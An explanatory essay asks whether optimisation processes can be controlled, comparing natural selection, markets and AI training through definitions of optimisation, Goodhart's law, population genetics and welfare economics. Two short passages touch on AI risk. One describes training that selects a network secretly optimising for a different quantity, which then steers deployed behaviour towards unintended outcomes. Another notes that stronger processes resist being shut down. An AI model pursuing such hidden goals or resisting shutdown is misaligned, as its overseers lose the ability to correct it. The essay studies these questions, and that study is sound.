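# Can powerful optimisation processes be controlled? Markets, evolution and advanced AI compared

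## What an optimisation process is and what controlling one means

An optimisation process reliably moves a system from many different starting points towards states that rank high by some standard. In natural selection, the usual example, organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over many generations bodies come to fit their surroundings. Markets arguably belong in the same class, since prices and competition shift labour and capital towards whatever pays. So does the training of an AI system, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system until it scores well on some measure. All three produce things that nobody designed in detail, such as eyes, supply chains and the inner workings of a language model.

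Nobody steers evolution as a whole, and governments steer markets only in part. Some writers on the long-term future infer that people will also be unable to steer advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Others reply that engineers build AI systems on purpose, choose what to train them on and can switch them off, whereas evolution had no engineers. Both arguments depend on the words "optimisation" and "control", and neither word has an agreed meaning. In *Defining optimization*, Altair counts a formal definition of an optimising system among the unsolved core problems of the research group Dovetail.

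### Measuring optimisation in bits

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimising, in mathematics, as choosing from a set an object that no other object in the set outscores. Evolution, markets and AI training rarely meet that standard, because they settle on things that are good but not the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a looser notion in *Optimization* (2008), using the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but somebody clearly optimised it, since almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car.

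Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, puts a number on this. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, and find the share of them that are at least as good as the one that happened. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the process exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Twenty bits corresponds to about one in a million. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which counts as 2 bits because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good.

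The number of bits depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to be at any of 32 whole-degree temperatures, and a thermostat brings it to the one its owner set. That is 5 bits of optimisation. In a mild climate, where the room would be at that temperature half the time without heating, the same result is only 1 bit. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and concluded that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. This seems right, and it means that nobody can rank evolution, markets and AI training by their bits, because all possible organisms and all possible economies have no common baseline. Yudkowsky concedes that exact measurement is impossible outside small formal domains. He also distinguishes power from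 efficiency, which is power divided by the resources spent, and calls evolution stupid by human standards because its efficiency is low.

For Yudkowsky, a high score is not enough to justify saying that a system has goals. Thirty heads in a row is a one-in-a-billion result for a fair coin, but if the coin has heads on both sides, there is no reason to talk about its goals. His rule is that describing a system in terms of goals must give better predictions than any simpler mechanical description. It typically does when people can foresee where the system will end up but not how it will get there. For anyone who played Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, its victory was far easier to predict than its moves.

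*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a calculation. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit), one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score depends on how far the behaviour is from random, whether the mouse goes towards the cheese or away from it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such verdicts depend on which things the analyst takes the world to contain (the analyst's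 ontology).

### Optimisation as recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour over time. Such a system tends to move from a wide set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, so a growing tree qualifies even though no part of it optimises the rest. Flint also asks whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change could direct it towards a different set of configurations without making it less robust. Altering a few memory cells will make a robot put a vase in a different place, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

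Four objects show where the two definitions agree and where they part.

A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate, so any definition that only compares results with and without the object will count the cap as an optimiser. Filan offered it as a counterexample for that reason in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). He admits that Yudkowsky's full criterion excludes the cap, since "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. But he dislikes this solution because it makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. A program would stop being an optimiser for anyone who had its source code and could compute what it will do. Flint excludes the cap on physical grounds, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in.

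The definitions disagree about a ball rolling into a valley. On Yudkowsky's criterion there is no need to mention optimisation, because elementary mechanics is enough to predict the ball's path. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case of optimisation, because it still reaches the bottom after a push. A wall across the slope would stop it, unless there were also a robot tasked with getting it down. Flint treats the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree. Altair accepts the same consequence and treats agents as the interesting cases.

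A thermostat passes Flint's test easily. The room's temperature recovers after someone opens a window and settles at a new level after someone turns the dial, but it does neither if the sensor is broken. The thermostat is a borderline case on Yudkowsky's criterion. Its mechanism has a short description, "the heater comes on below 20 degrees", but someone who doesn't know when visitors will open the door can predict the evening's temperature better than the heater's switching times.

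A chess program meets both definitions. Its opponent's moves are disturbances chosen to stop it from winning, and it still beats most opponents. It is also retargetable, because reversing one sign in the code that scores positions would make it play to lose.

Flint's approach is more practical for comparing evolution, markets and AI because one can disturb a process and watch what it does, without counting possible worlds. It also requires a weaker assumption, that a process moves reliably in some direction, whether or not it maximises anything. This helps because biologists dispute whether selection maximises fitness, and economists dispute whether markets maximise anything.

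### How AI training works

The standard method of training is gradient descent, and Flint's small example of it is a program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a guess, x, and an error, (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At each step it computes the slope of the error at x and moves x slightly downhill. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the guess rises to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and eventually settles near 1.4142. Overwrite the guess with 3 while the program runs and it still gets there. (Flint suggests that any number would do, which is a little generous. A negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, and from a guess above about 22 each step overshoots by more than the last. Basins have edges.)

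In place of x, a neural network has up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce an error, such as how badly the network predicted the next word of a text. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can score the result. The system acts, in a game or a piece of software, and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters, usually by gradient descent again, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers choose the error or reward, the data and the form of the network, but they do not write the resulting behaviour.

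### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, thinks that "optimisation" conflates two processes, selection and control. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) describes selection as generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. In control, the system acts once in the world, and every move counts and changes which moves remain. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, and so find the missile's target by trying different places.

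Selection and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller in its game, where it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of candidates. A thermostat controls without any search. Gradient descent in a laboratory is selection, and Demski notes that few people would run it on a live service, because performance can fall sharply before it improves. He also classes natural selection as selection, but grants that it fits awkwardly. Each candidate organism lives or dies in the real world, and much the same is true of firms in a market.

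This matters for safety because mistakes can do more harm once the candidates leave the laboratory. Filan describes a developer who uses reinforcement learning to select a network that earns high reward, without knowing that the network itself optimises for some other quantity that has so far correlated with the reward. Selection has then produced a controller, which, once deployed, may steer towards outcomes the developer never intended.

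### The four levers

Call anyone who tries to direct an optimisation process its designer, whether a breeder, a regulator or an AI developer. A designer may hold up to four levers:

- the target, which is the standard by which the process in fact selects, whether or not anyone chose it
- the variation on offer, meaning which candidates the process gets to choose among
- inspection of the results, closely enough to tell good ones from bad
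- the power to stop the process or reverse what it has done

A process is controllable to the extent that its designer knows where it should go, can observe it and can steer it. In control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, the word has a narrower meaning. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs could drive it from any state to any other in finite time, even if nobody can observe the system or knows which state it should reach.

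Designers can commonly control some parts of an optimisation process but not others. Someone can catch a rolling ball but cannot easily change which way is down. In an online debate, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one commenter distinguished natural selection from flowing water by whether people can change the target, since people who change an environment change which traits count as fit. They still do not choose which mutations occur. An AI developer sets the reward, picks the training tasks and can halt the run, but may still be unable to tell from the parameters what the finished system will pursue. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that people could check against a program's internals for this purpose. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

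A process also tends to become harder to stop as it gets stronger in Flint's sense. Robustness is recovery from disturbance, and an attempt to shut a process down is a disturbance. In Flint's example, a tree cut off at the base of its trunk sprouts a new trunk.

### Goodhart's law

Even keeping the process on target is harder than it looks, because designers can seldom select directly for what they want. Instead, they select for a measurable proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart’s Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

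In 1902, Hanoi's French rulers feared bubonic plague and wanted fewer rats, so they paid residents for severed rat tails. The historian Michael Vann recounts the episode in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, and some people began to farm rats, according to IFLScience's *The Great Rat Massacre of 1902 and How It Backfired Spectacularly*. Once the rulers paid for tails, a severed tail was no longer a fair sign of a dead rat.

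Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of failure adversarial, because people with aims of their own broke the link. Links can also break without any cheating. Every inexact proxy mixes what the designer wants with noise, so choosing the highest scores rewards luck as well as merit. If merit and luck follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a winner's lead over the mean is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this "regressional" effect unavoidable, but by itself it only makes the winner less good than the score suggests, and still better than average. Their other two mechanisms can do more damage. A relationship may hold in ordinary conditions and fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Or the designer's own intervention may undo the relationship, as when a planner puts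 up so many windmills in one place that they change the wind. In all of these cases the harm depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially serious for AI.

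## What natural selection optimises

Nobody chose a target for natural selection, but which features become common still depends on fitness, the expected number of offspring that a type of organism leaves. A stronger claim is that evolution maximises fitness, pushing populations towards the highest level available to them. Birch reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that ecologists who study evolution often take this claim for granted, while most population geneticists, who study the mathematics of gene frequencies, doubt that anyone could justify it. Arguments from evolution to AI depend on what evolution was optimising, so anyone who makes one needs to know which group is right.

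### From Lewontin's conditions to the Price equation

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference. None of these conditions is specific to genes, so people have also applied them to firms and computer programs.

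The third condition, heredity, is easy to overlook. Some stars burn longer than others, so long-lived stars are over-represented in the night sky. But as Yudkowsky points out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), a star does not pass its long life on to other stars, so we should not expect stars to have intricate internal machinery for burning longer.

The geneticist George Price turned these ideas into an equation in the early 1970s. Take a population of parents of several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has fitness fᵢ, and has an amount zᵢ of some trait, such as height. Write f̄ for mean fitness and z̄ for the mean of the trait. A type that leaves twice the average number of offspring will have twice its old share among the parents of the next generation, so type i's share of the offspring is qᵢ × fᵢ/f̄. If its offspring differ from it by Δzᵢ on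 average, then the trait's new mean is the sum, over all types, of

qᵢ × (fᵢ/f̄) × (zᵢ + Δzᵢ).

Subtracting the old mean leaves two terms:

change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[(f/f̄) × Δz].

E is the average over all parents. Cov is covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Relative fitness, f/f̄, averages 1, so subtracting z̄ produces a covariance. In words, the mean of a trait changes by its covariance with relative fitness, plus any change between parents and offspring.

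Suppose half of a population has a trait and a fitness of 1.1, the other half lacks it and has a fitness of 1.0, and offspring always match their parents. Scoring the trait as 1 when present and 0 when absent makes its mean the share of the population that has it. Mean fitness is 1.05. The average of fitness times trait is 0.55, and the product of their averages is 0.525, so the covariance between fitness and trait is 0.025. Dividing this by mean fitness gives about 0.024, so the trait's share rises from 0.500 to about 0.524. Counting offspring directly gives the same share, because carriers produce 110 of every 210.

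The equation holds for almost any population because it assumes so little. It takes each individual's fitness as given and does not explain why some reproduce more than others. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, concedes that on their own such statements have "the arid character of accounting identities". The equation can still rule out some outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose bearer saves the species from extinction. Because the rescue benefits carriers and non-carriers equally, the gene does not covary with relative fitness and so does not become more common.

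### Fisher's theorem

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly,

change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄.

This is a simple version of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In the example, each half of the population lies 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025 and mean fitness rises by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024, from 1.05 to about 1.0524. Variance is never negative, so under these assumptions mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when no differences in fitness remain. The increase slows as selection reduces the variation, and by the time 99% of the population has the trait, mean fitness rises by less than 0.0001 per generation.

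The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured possible populations as a landscape whose height is mean fitness, with selection driving a population up to the nearest peak. Many biologists read the theorem as proof of this picture, but even taken at face value, the theorem is too weak to prove it, because mean fitness can stop short of a peak even if it never falls. Under slightly more realistic assumptions, mean fitness can fall.

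### When mean fitness falls

Mutation alone can make mean fitness fall. Suppose that in the example 5% of carriers' offspring lose the trait and nobody gains it. The trait's share now drops from 50% to 49.8% in the first generation, even though carriers still have 10% more offspring than everyone else. It keeps dropping until it reaches 45%, where the advantage and the losses balance and mean fitness has fallen from 1.05 to 1.045. If 10% of carriers' offspring lose the trait, it disappears. These rates are far higher than the mutation rate at any single point in an animal's DNA, but the direction is realistic, since most mutations that affect fitness reduce it.

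Mutation can also change which design wins. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the biological theory before adapting it to AI systems that design their successors, and gives a formula for the long-run growth rate, λ, of a population living on a smooth fitness peak:

λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2).

Here f_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which organisms vary, and ν is the square of a typical mutation's size divided by the square of the peak's width. For example, in two dimensions, a narrow peak with a height of 3 and ν = 0.5 has a growth rate of 1.5. A peak about three times as wide, with a height of 2 and ν = 0.05, has a growth rate of 1.6, so it wins despite being lower. Organisms at the top of the narrow peak reproduce faster than any others, but mutation makes many of their offspring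 much less fit. If ν is ten times smaller on both peaks, the narrow one wins by 2.4 to 1.9.

Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments support it. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes a test with small self-copying computer programs. Forty pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, evolved in conditions that were identical except for the mutation rate. Caltech reported that in 12 of the pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 cases the slower copier won once the rate was high enough. Harris also cites experiments with viruses that confirmed the prediction.

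A different problem arises when an individual's fitness depends on what the others are like, which biologists call frequency dependence. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives the example of selfishness, where each individual does better by being selfish but everyone does worse when others are. As an illustration, let p be the selfish share of the population, and let selfless individuals have fitness 1 − 0.3p and selfish ones 1.1 − 0.3p. At p = 0.5 the fitnesses are 0.85 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.90. In the next generation the selfish share rises to 0.528, and mean fitness falls to 0.894. This continues until everyone is selfish and has a fitness of 0.8, whereas a population without any selfish members would have a fitness of 1.0. In this example, selection among individuals brings the group's mean fitness to its lowest possible value without any interference from mutation or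 accident.

Sexual reproduction adds another complication because offspring do not copy either parent. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, a population in which everyone had exactly one copy would have the highest possible mean fitness. But if its members mated at random, a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter would have none, so mean fitness would fall within one generation. Selection cannot prevent this, and such populations settle at a stable mixture that includes many people with a less fit combination. Birch also cites a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which two genes interact, mean fitness falls, and the population settles far from any fitness peak.

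### Does selection have a goal?

Birch divides the idea that selection maximises fitness into four claims. Each concerns either the population's average fitness or each individual's, and describes either where evolution stops or which way it moves. Each is hard to reconcile with a well-understood kind of case.

| Claim | A case that tells against it |
|---|---|
| A population is at a stable resting point if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | The selfish population, which comes to rest at 0.8 |
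| Selection reliably pushes mean fitness upwards | The same population on its way from 0.90 to 0.8 |
| A population is at a stable resting point if and only if every individual has the fittest form available | The sickle-cell gene, whose stable mixture includes less fit individuals |
| Selection reliably moves a population towards a state in which every individual has that form | Types that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, and so replace one another in cycles |

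Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, is the best-known defender of maximisation, and he readily gives up the first two claims. He calls mean fitness "a false trail". A biologist who asks why an eye is nearly spherical wants to know which shape would best serve an individual animal, given what its body can do. The average fitness of the population is irrelevant to that question. Grafen writes the question as an optimisation problem: choose a form φ from a set Φ of possible forms to maximise its fitness f(φ). One advantage is that people can discuss the problem without claiming that any real population has solved it.

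Grafen then proves links between this problem and the Price equation. Roughly, if every individual has the best form in the set, then selection has no differences to act on and no alternative in the set would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds. The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that inheritance is fair, and the simplest versions also leave out social behaviour. To include it, Grafen replaced an individual's number of offspring with inclusive fitness, which also counts the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. This idea comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who showed in 1964 that helping can spread when r × B > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the relative gains and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative has to gain more than twice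 as many offspring as the helper loses.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept the proofs but deny that they justify what ecologists assume. The links would hold even if genetic obstacles constantly kept the best forms from taking over. Ecologists who expect well-designed animals are also assuming that mutation and development offer a wide range of forms to select from, and that the genetic system will not stop the best one from spreading. If their research succeeds, that is evidence for these assumptions, and the theorems add little to it. Birch's objection is more technical. In a population where everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene, nobody is fitter than anyone else and no available form would do better, so Grafen's conditions hold even though the population is about to change drastically.

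Gardner defends the maximising picture differently, using a reading of Fisher's theorem that Price proposed in 1972. On this reading, the theorem describes only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection. In the selfishness example, selection of fitter individuals adds about 0.0028 to mean fitness (the variance in fitness divided by the mean). What Fisher called the deterioration of the environment, here the company of more selfish neighbours, subtracts about 0.0083. Gardner thinks the first part matters more because it points in the direction evolution takes. Someone who assumes that individuals act as if to maximise their own fitness will correctly predict that selfishness spreads, but would predict the opposite by looking at the population's mean fitness.

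Birch objects that the neighbours became more selfish because of selection, so it makes little sense to credit selection with the gain and blame the environment for the loss. He seems right about the causes, and Gardner seems right about which assumption predicts better. Their positions are closer than they sound, since Gardner rejects the idea that organisms are perfectly adapted and claims only that they look designed for something. Birch concludes that theory alone does not support the four claims, not that they are all false. He would rather find the special conditions under which selection does maximise fitness, then ask whether a well-adapted species met them in its past.

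In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An organism can qualify as an agent because its many traits serve a single purpose, enhancing its fitness. This does not imply that selection also pursues a goal, or even that it typically produces adaptations.

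The selfish population shows how a process can optimise strongly without maximising anything its members would want. The population is an optimising system by Flint's definition, since it ends up entirely selfish from any mixed starting point and returns there if someone adds a few selfless individuals. Yet mean fitness is lowest when every member is selfish. Selection has a target only in the narrow sense of relative reproductive success among the variants present, and that standard can shift as the numbers of each variant change.

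### How much selection it takes to build an eye

A process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still achieve very little. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky puts numbers on the speed of natural selection, using standard approximations from population genetics. If carriers of a new gene have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, and the population has N members, the gene needs about

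2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread to everyone. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, this is about 768 generations. For an advantage of 1% in a population of a million, it is 2,763, which for humans would mean roughly 70,000 years.

Most such genes never get that far. A new mutation starts in a single individual, who may die childless for unrelated reasons, and the chance that it eventually spreads to the whole population is only about 2s, or 6% for a 3% advantage. (Both formulas work only for small advantages. As a commenter noticed, the second gives a gene with a 75% advantage a 150% chance of success.)

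Complex organs take even longer to evolve because their parts depend on one another. If gene B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals who also have gene A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. In practice, A has to become common first, then B, then whatever depends on B. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

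For this reason, he argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, competition among things that copy themselves is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He lists seven conditions:

- there are entities that replicate
- their characteristics vary substantially
- their rates of reproduction vary substantially
- characteristics and reproduction stay correlated over time
- offspring inherit characteristics accurately, over many generations
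- new individuals frequently replace a large part of the breeding population
- all of this continues through many rounds

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection happens, and Yudkowsky's additions concern how much of it can accumulate. Accurate inheritance is the most demanding of these additions. Copying DNA introduces about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for others to build on it. If great-great-grandchildren no longer resembled their great-great-grandparents, no more than about four generations of selection could accumulate. Yudkowsky thinks that business firms don't pass on their traits accurately enough.

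A designer who wants to prevent evolution can therefore try to remove just one of the conditions. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, for microscopic self-copying machines whose building instructions are encrypted so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole text. Copying errors would then almost never produce a working variant, so selection would have very little to act on. One commenter on the post doubted that this safeguard would last, because machines that must constantly decrypt their own instructions and cannot adapt to new threats are at a disadvantage against machines without the encryption.

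Another commenter accepted that complex structures might require all seven conditions but replied that selection can have serious practical effects without building any. In one of the commenter's examples, self-copying machines replicate until a separate circuit switches them off, and an error produces one machine whose descendants lack a working switch. If the machines copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, as in Yudkowsky's own illustration, and have enough raw material, the faulty machine would have a trillion descendants after 40 doublings, or about 11 hours. The other example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about space colonists racing to use up resources. The most wasteful and fastest-spreading colonists might be very rare at the start and still come to dominate the frontier. In both cases Lewontin's three conditions are enough, provided that the dangerous variant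 already exists or could arise from a single error.

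## What markets optimise

Economists have made two different claims about what markets optimise. The first is that when people trade at common prices, goods and labour end up in their best uses, on some definition of "best". The second is that competition removes badly run firms and leaves well-run ones, much as natural selection removes unfit organisms. People often confuse the two claims, but either could be true without the other. For example, neighbours who swap surplus vegetables reallocate goods without putting any firm out of business.

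### Prices and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek begins by imagining a planner who knows everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every way of using them. This planner could find the best use of resources by logic alone. Economists had already worked out that, in the best allocation, the rate at which one good is worth trading for another must be the same in every use. If a baker would give three eggs for a bag of flour and a pasta maker would give only one, both gain when the pasta maker sells the baker a bag for two eggs.

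No central planner has all the knowledge needed to allocate an economy's resources. Much of it is knowledge of what Hayek calls "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and statistics lose them because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location and quality. So the people on the spot should make the decisions, but they also need to know how their situation fits into the wider economy.

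They can learn this from prices. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. In either case the price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so users of those substitutes also economise. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compares producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

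This fits Flint's definition of an optimising system fairly well, with the closed mine as the disturbance. Hayek doubts that the adjustments are ever perfect and claims only that people move in the right direction. He is less clear about what makes a direction right. He wants the best use of resources for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", but this does not settle how to weigh one person's ends against another's.

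### The first welfare theorem

Economists usually avoid that comparison by using a weaker standard. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Equilibrium here means a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, firms choose their most profitable plans, and supply matches demand. The theorem needs three main assumptions:

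- markets are complete, so everything that anyone cares about has a price
- everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is big enough to influence them
- nobody is ever fully satisfied, so that some slightly different bundle would always be better for them

The proof is short for people who only trade what they already own. Suppose some other division of the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have afforded something slightly better. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.

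Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls these assumptions extraordinarily weak. They are weak mathematically, since the proof used nothing about how tastes or technology are shaped, but real economies often violate them. Many firms can influence prices, and many things have no price at all. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and the theorem no longer applies unless something like a tax replaces the missing price.

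The theorem also assumes that the market has reached equilibrium, and does not show whether trading leads there. Birch found the same gap between claims about where evolution stops and claims about which way it moves.

Even where the theorem holds, an efficient outcome may be far from the best one. If two people both like apples and there are ten to share, every division that wastes none is efficient, including one that gives all ten to one person. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This is efficient if nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain except at another's expense. Starvation can also be efficient, if it can't be relieved without making some of the people who would survive anyway worse off. The standard also depends on the assumption that people are better off whenever they get what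 they choose, which most governments reject in some cases, such as when they ban narcotics or make children go to school.

The theorem does not determine which of the many efficient allocations a market will reach. That depends largely on who owns what at the start. Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, nearly any efficient allocation can be a market equilibrium if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. This theorem needs stricter assumptions, such as the absence of economies of scale. Hammond adds that the same distribution of wealth may allow several equilibria, and that the desired one may be unstable.

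### The quantity that a simple market maximises

For some simple markets one can write down exactly what the equilibrium maximises. In a Fisher market, buyers arrive with fixed budgets, which they have no other use for, and compete for a fixed stock of goods. Each good is worth a certain amount per unit to each buyer, and a buyer's utility, u, is the total worth of what they get. Let e be a buyer's budget. In equilibrium, the n buyers divide the goods in the way that maximises

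e₁ ln u₁ + e₂ ln u₂ + … + eₙ ln uₙ,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In words, the market maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility, weighted by their budgets.

This is the Eisenberg–Gale result of 1959. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) explains that Eisenberg and Gale wanted to pool the opinions of bettors who disagree about each horse's chances. Researchers later connected the formula with Fisher markets. Irfan proves in *Solving Fisher's Market* that the maximum is an equilibrium: all the goods sell, and buyers spend their whole budgets and buy only what gives them the most utility for their money. Each buyer looks after their own interests, and nobody has to calculate the sum.

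The same calculation gives each good a price, equal to the rate at which the weighted sum would rise if there were slightly more of that good. Hayek had noted that even an all-knowing planner would need such a number for each scarce resource, to avoid re-solving the whole problem after every small change.

Take two buyers with budgets of 9 and 1, and ten units of a single good. Total spending is 10, so the price is 1, and the buyers get nine units and one unit. To check this against the formula, let x be the richer buyer's share and maximise

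9 ln x + 1 ln (10 − x).

The slope is zero where 9/x = 1/(10 − x), which gives x = 9. The sum there is about 19.8, compared with 19.4 for an 8–2 split and 16.1 for an equal split. If both budgets were 5, the same formula would be highest at the equal split, so the target weights people by their wealth.

It also ignores how much each person needs the good. Suppose that every unit does the poorer buyer a hundred times as much good as before, perhaps because it is a medicine and she is ill. Her term becomes ln (100 × (10 − x)), which equals ln 100 + ln (10 − x). The ln 100 does not depend on x, so the best split is still nine to one. Someone who wanted to maximise total benefit would give her all ten units. She can show that she needs one good more than another by spending more of her money on it, but she cannot show that her need is greater than the other buyer's, because she is already spending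 all she has.

Adding a second good to the example also shows what markets do well. Suppose there are ten apples and ten pears. Ann gets 3 units of utility from each apple and 1 from each pear, and Bob gets the reverse. If both have budgets of 5, Ann buys all the apples, Bob buys all the pears, and each has a utility of 30. An equal split would have given each of them only 20. If Ann instead has a budget of 9 and Bob has a budget of 1, apples cost 0.75 and pears 0.25, so Ann buys all the apples and six of the pears, while Bob buys the other four. Ann's utility is then 36 and Bob's is 12. Both outcomes are efficient, and both maximise the weighted sum, but with different weights because the budgets differ.

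The formula does not cover whole economies. Most people get their budgets by selling their labour or something they own, so the weights depend on prices, which depend on what everyone else wants and can pay. The standard therefore changes while the market runs, as it does under selection in the selfish population.

Prices do not always pool knowledge accurately. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* models how bettors' opinions turn into odds. In several reasonable versions of the model, people bet too little on favourites and too much on longshots, relative to the bettors' average opinion of each horse's chances. Real racetracks show a similar pattern.

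### Selection by profit

The idea that markets optimise by selecting which firms stay in business has a separate history. Its best-known early statement is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists commonly assumed that firms maximise profit, but Alchian objects that profit maximisation cannot guide action under uncertainty. Every option has a range of possible outcomes, so a manager may have to choose between a higher average profit and a smaller risk of ruin, and neither choice is "the maximum".

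In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian proposes looking at which firms survive instead of what their managers intend. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving, even though none of them planned a route. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, without any traveller changing course.

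The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports leaving its workforce unchanged. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will come to use less labour even if no firm adjusts.

Alchian argues that to survive this selection, a firm needs positive profits but not the highest possible profits, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. Similarly, someone wins a race even if all the runners are slow. A firm can also survive through luck that looks like skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm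 that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many firms started.

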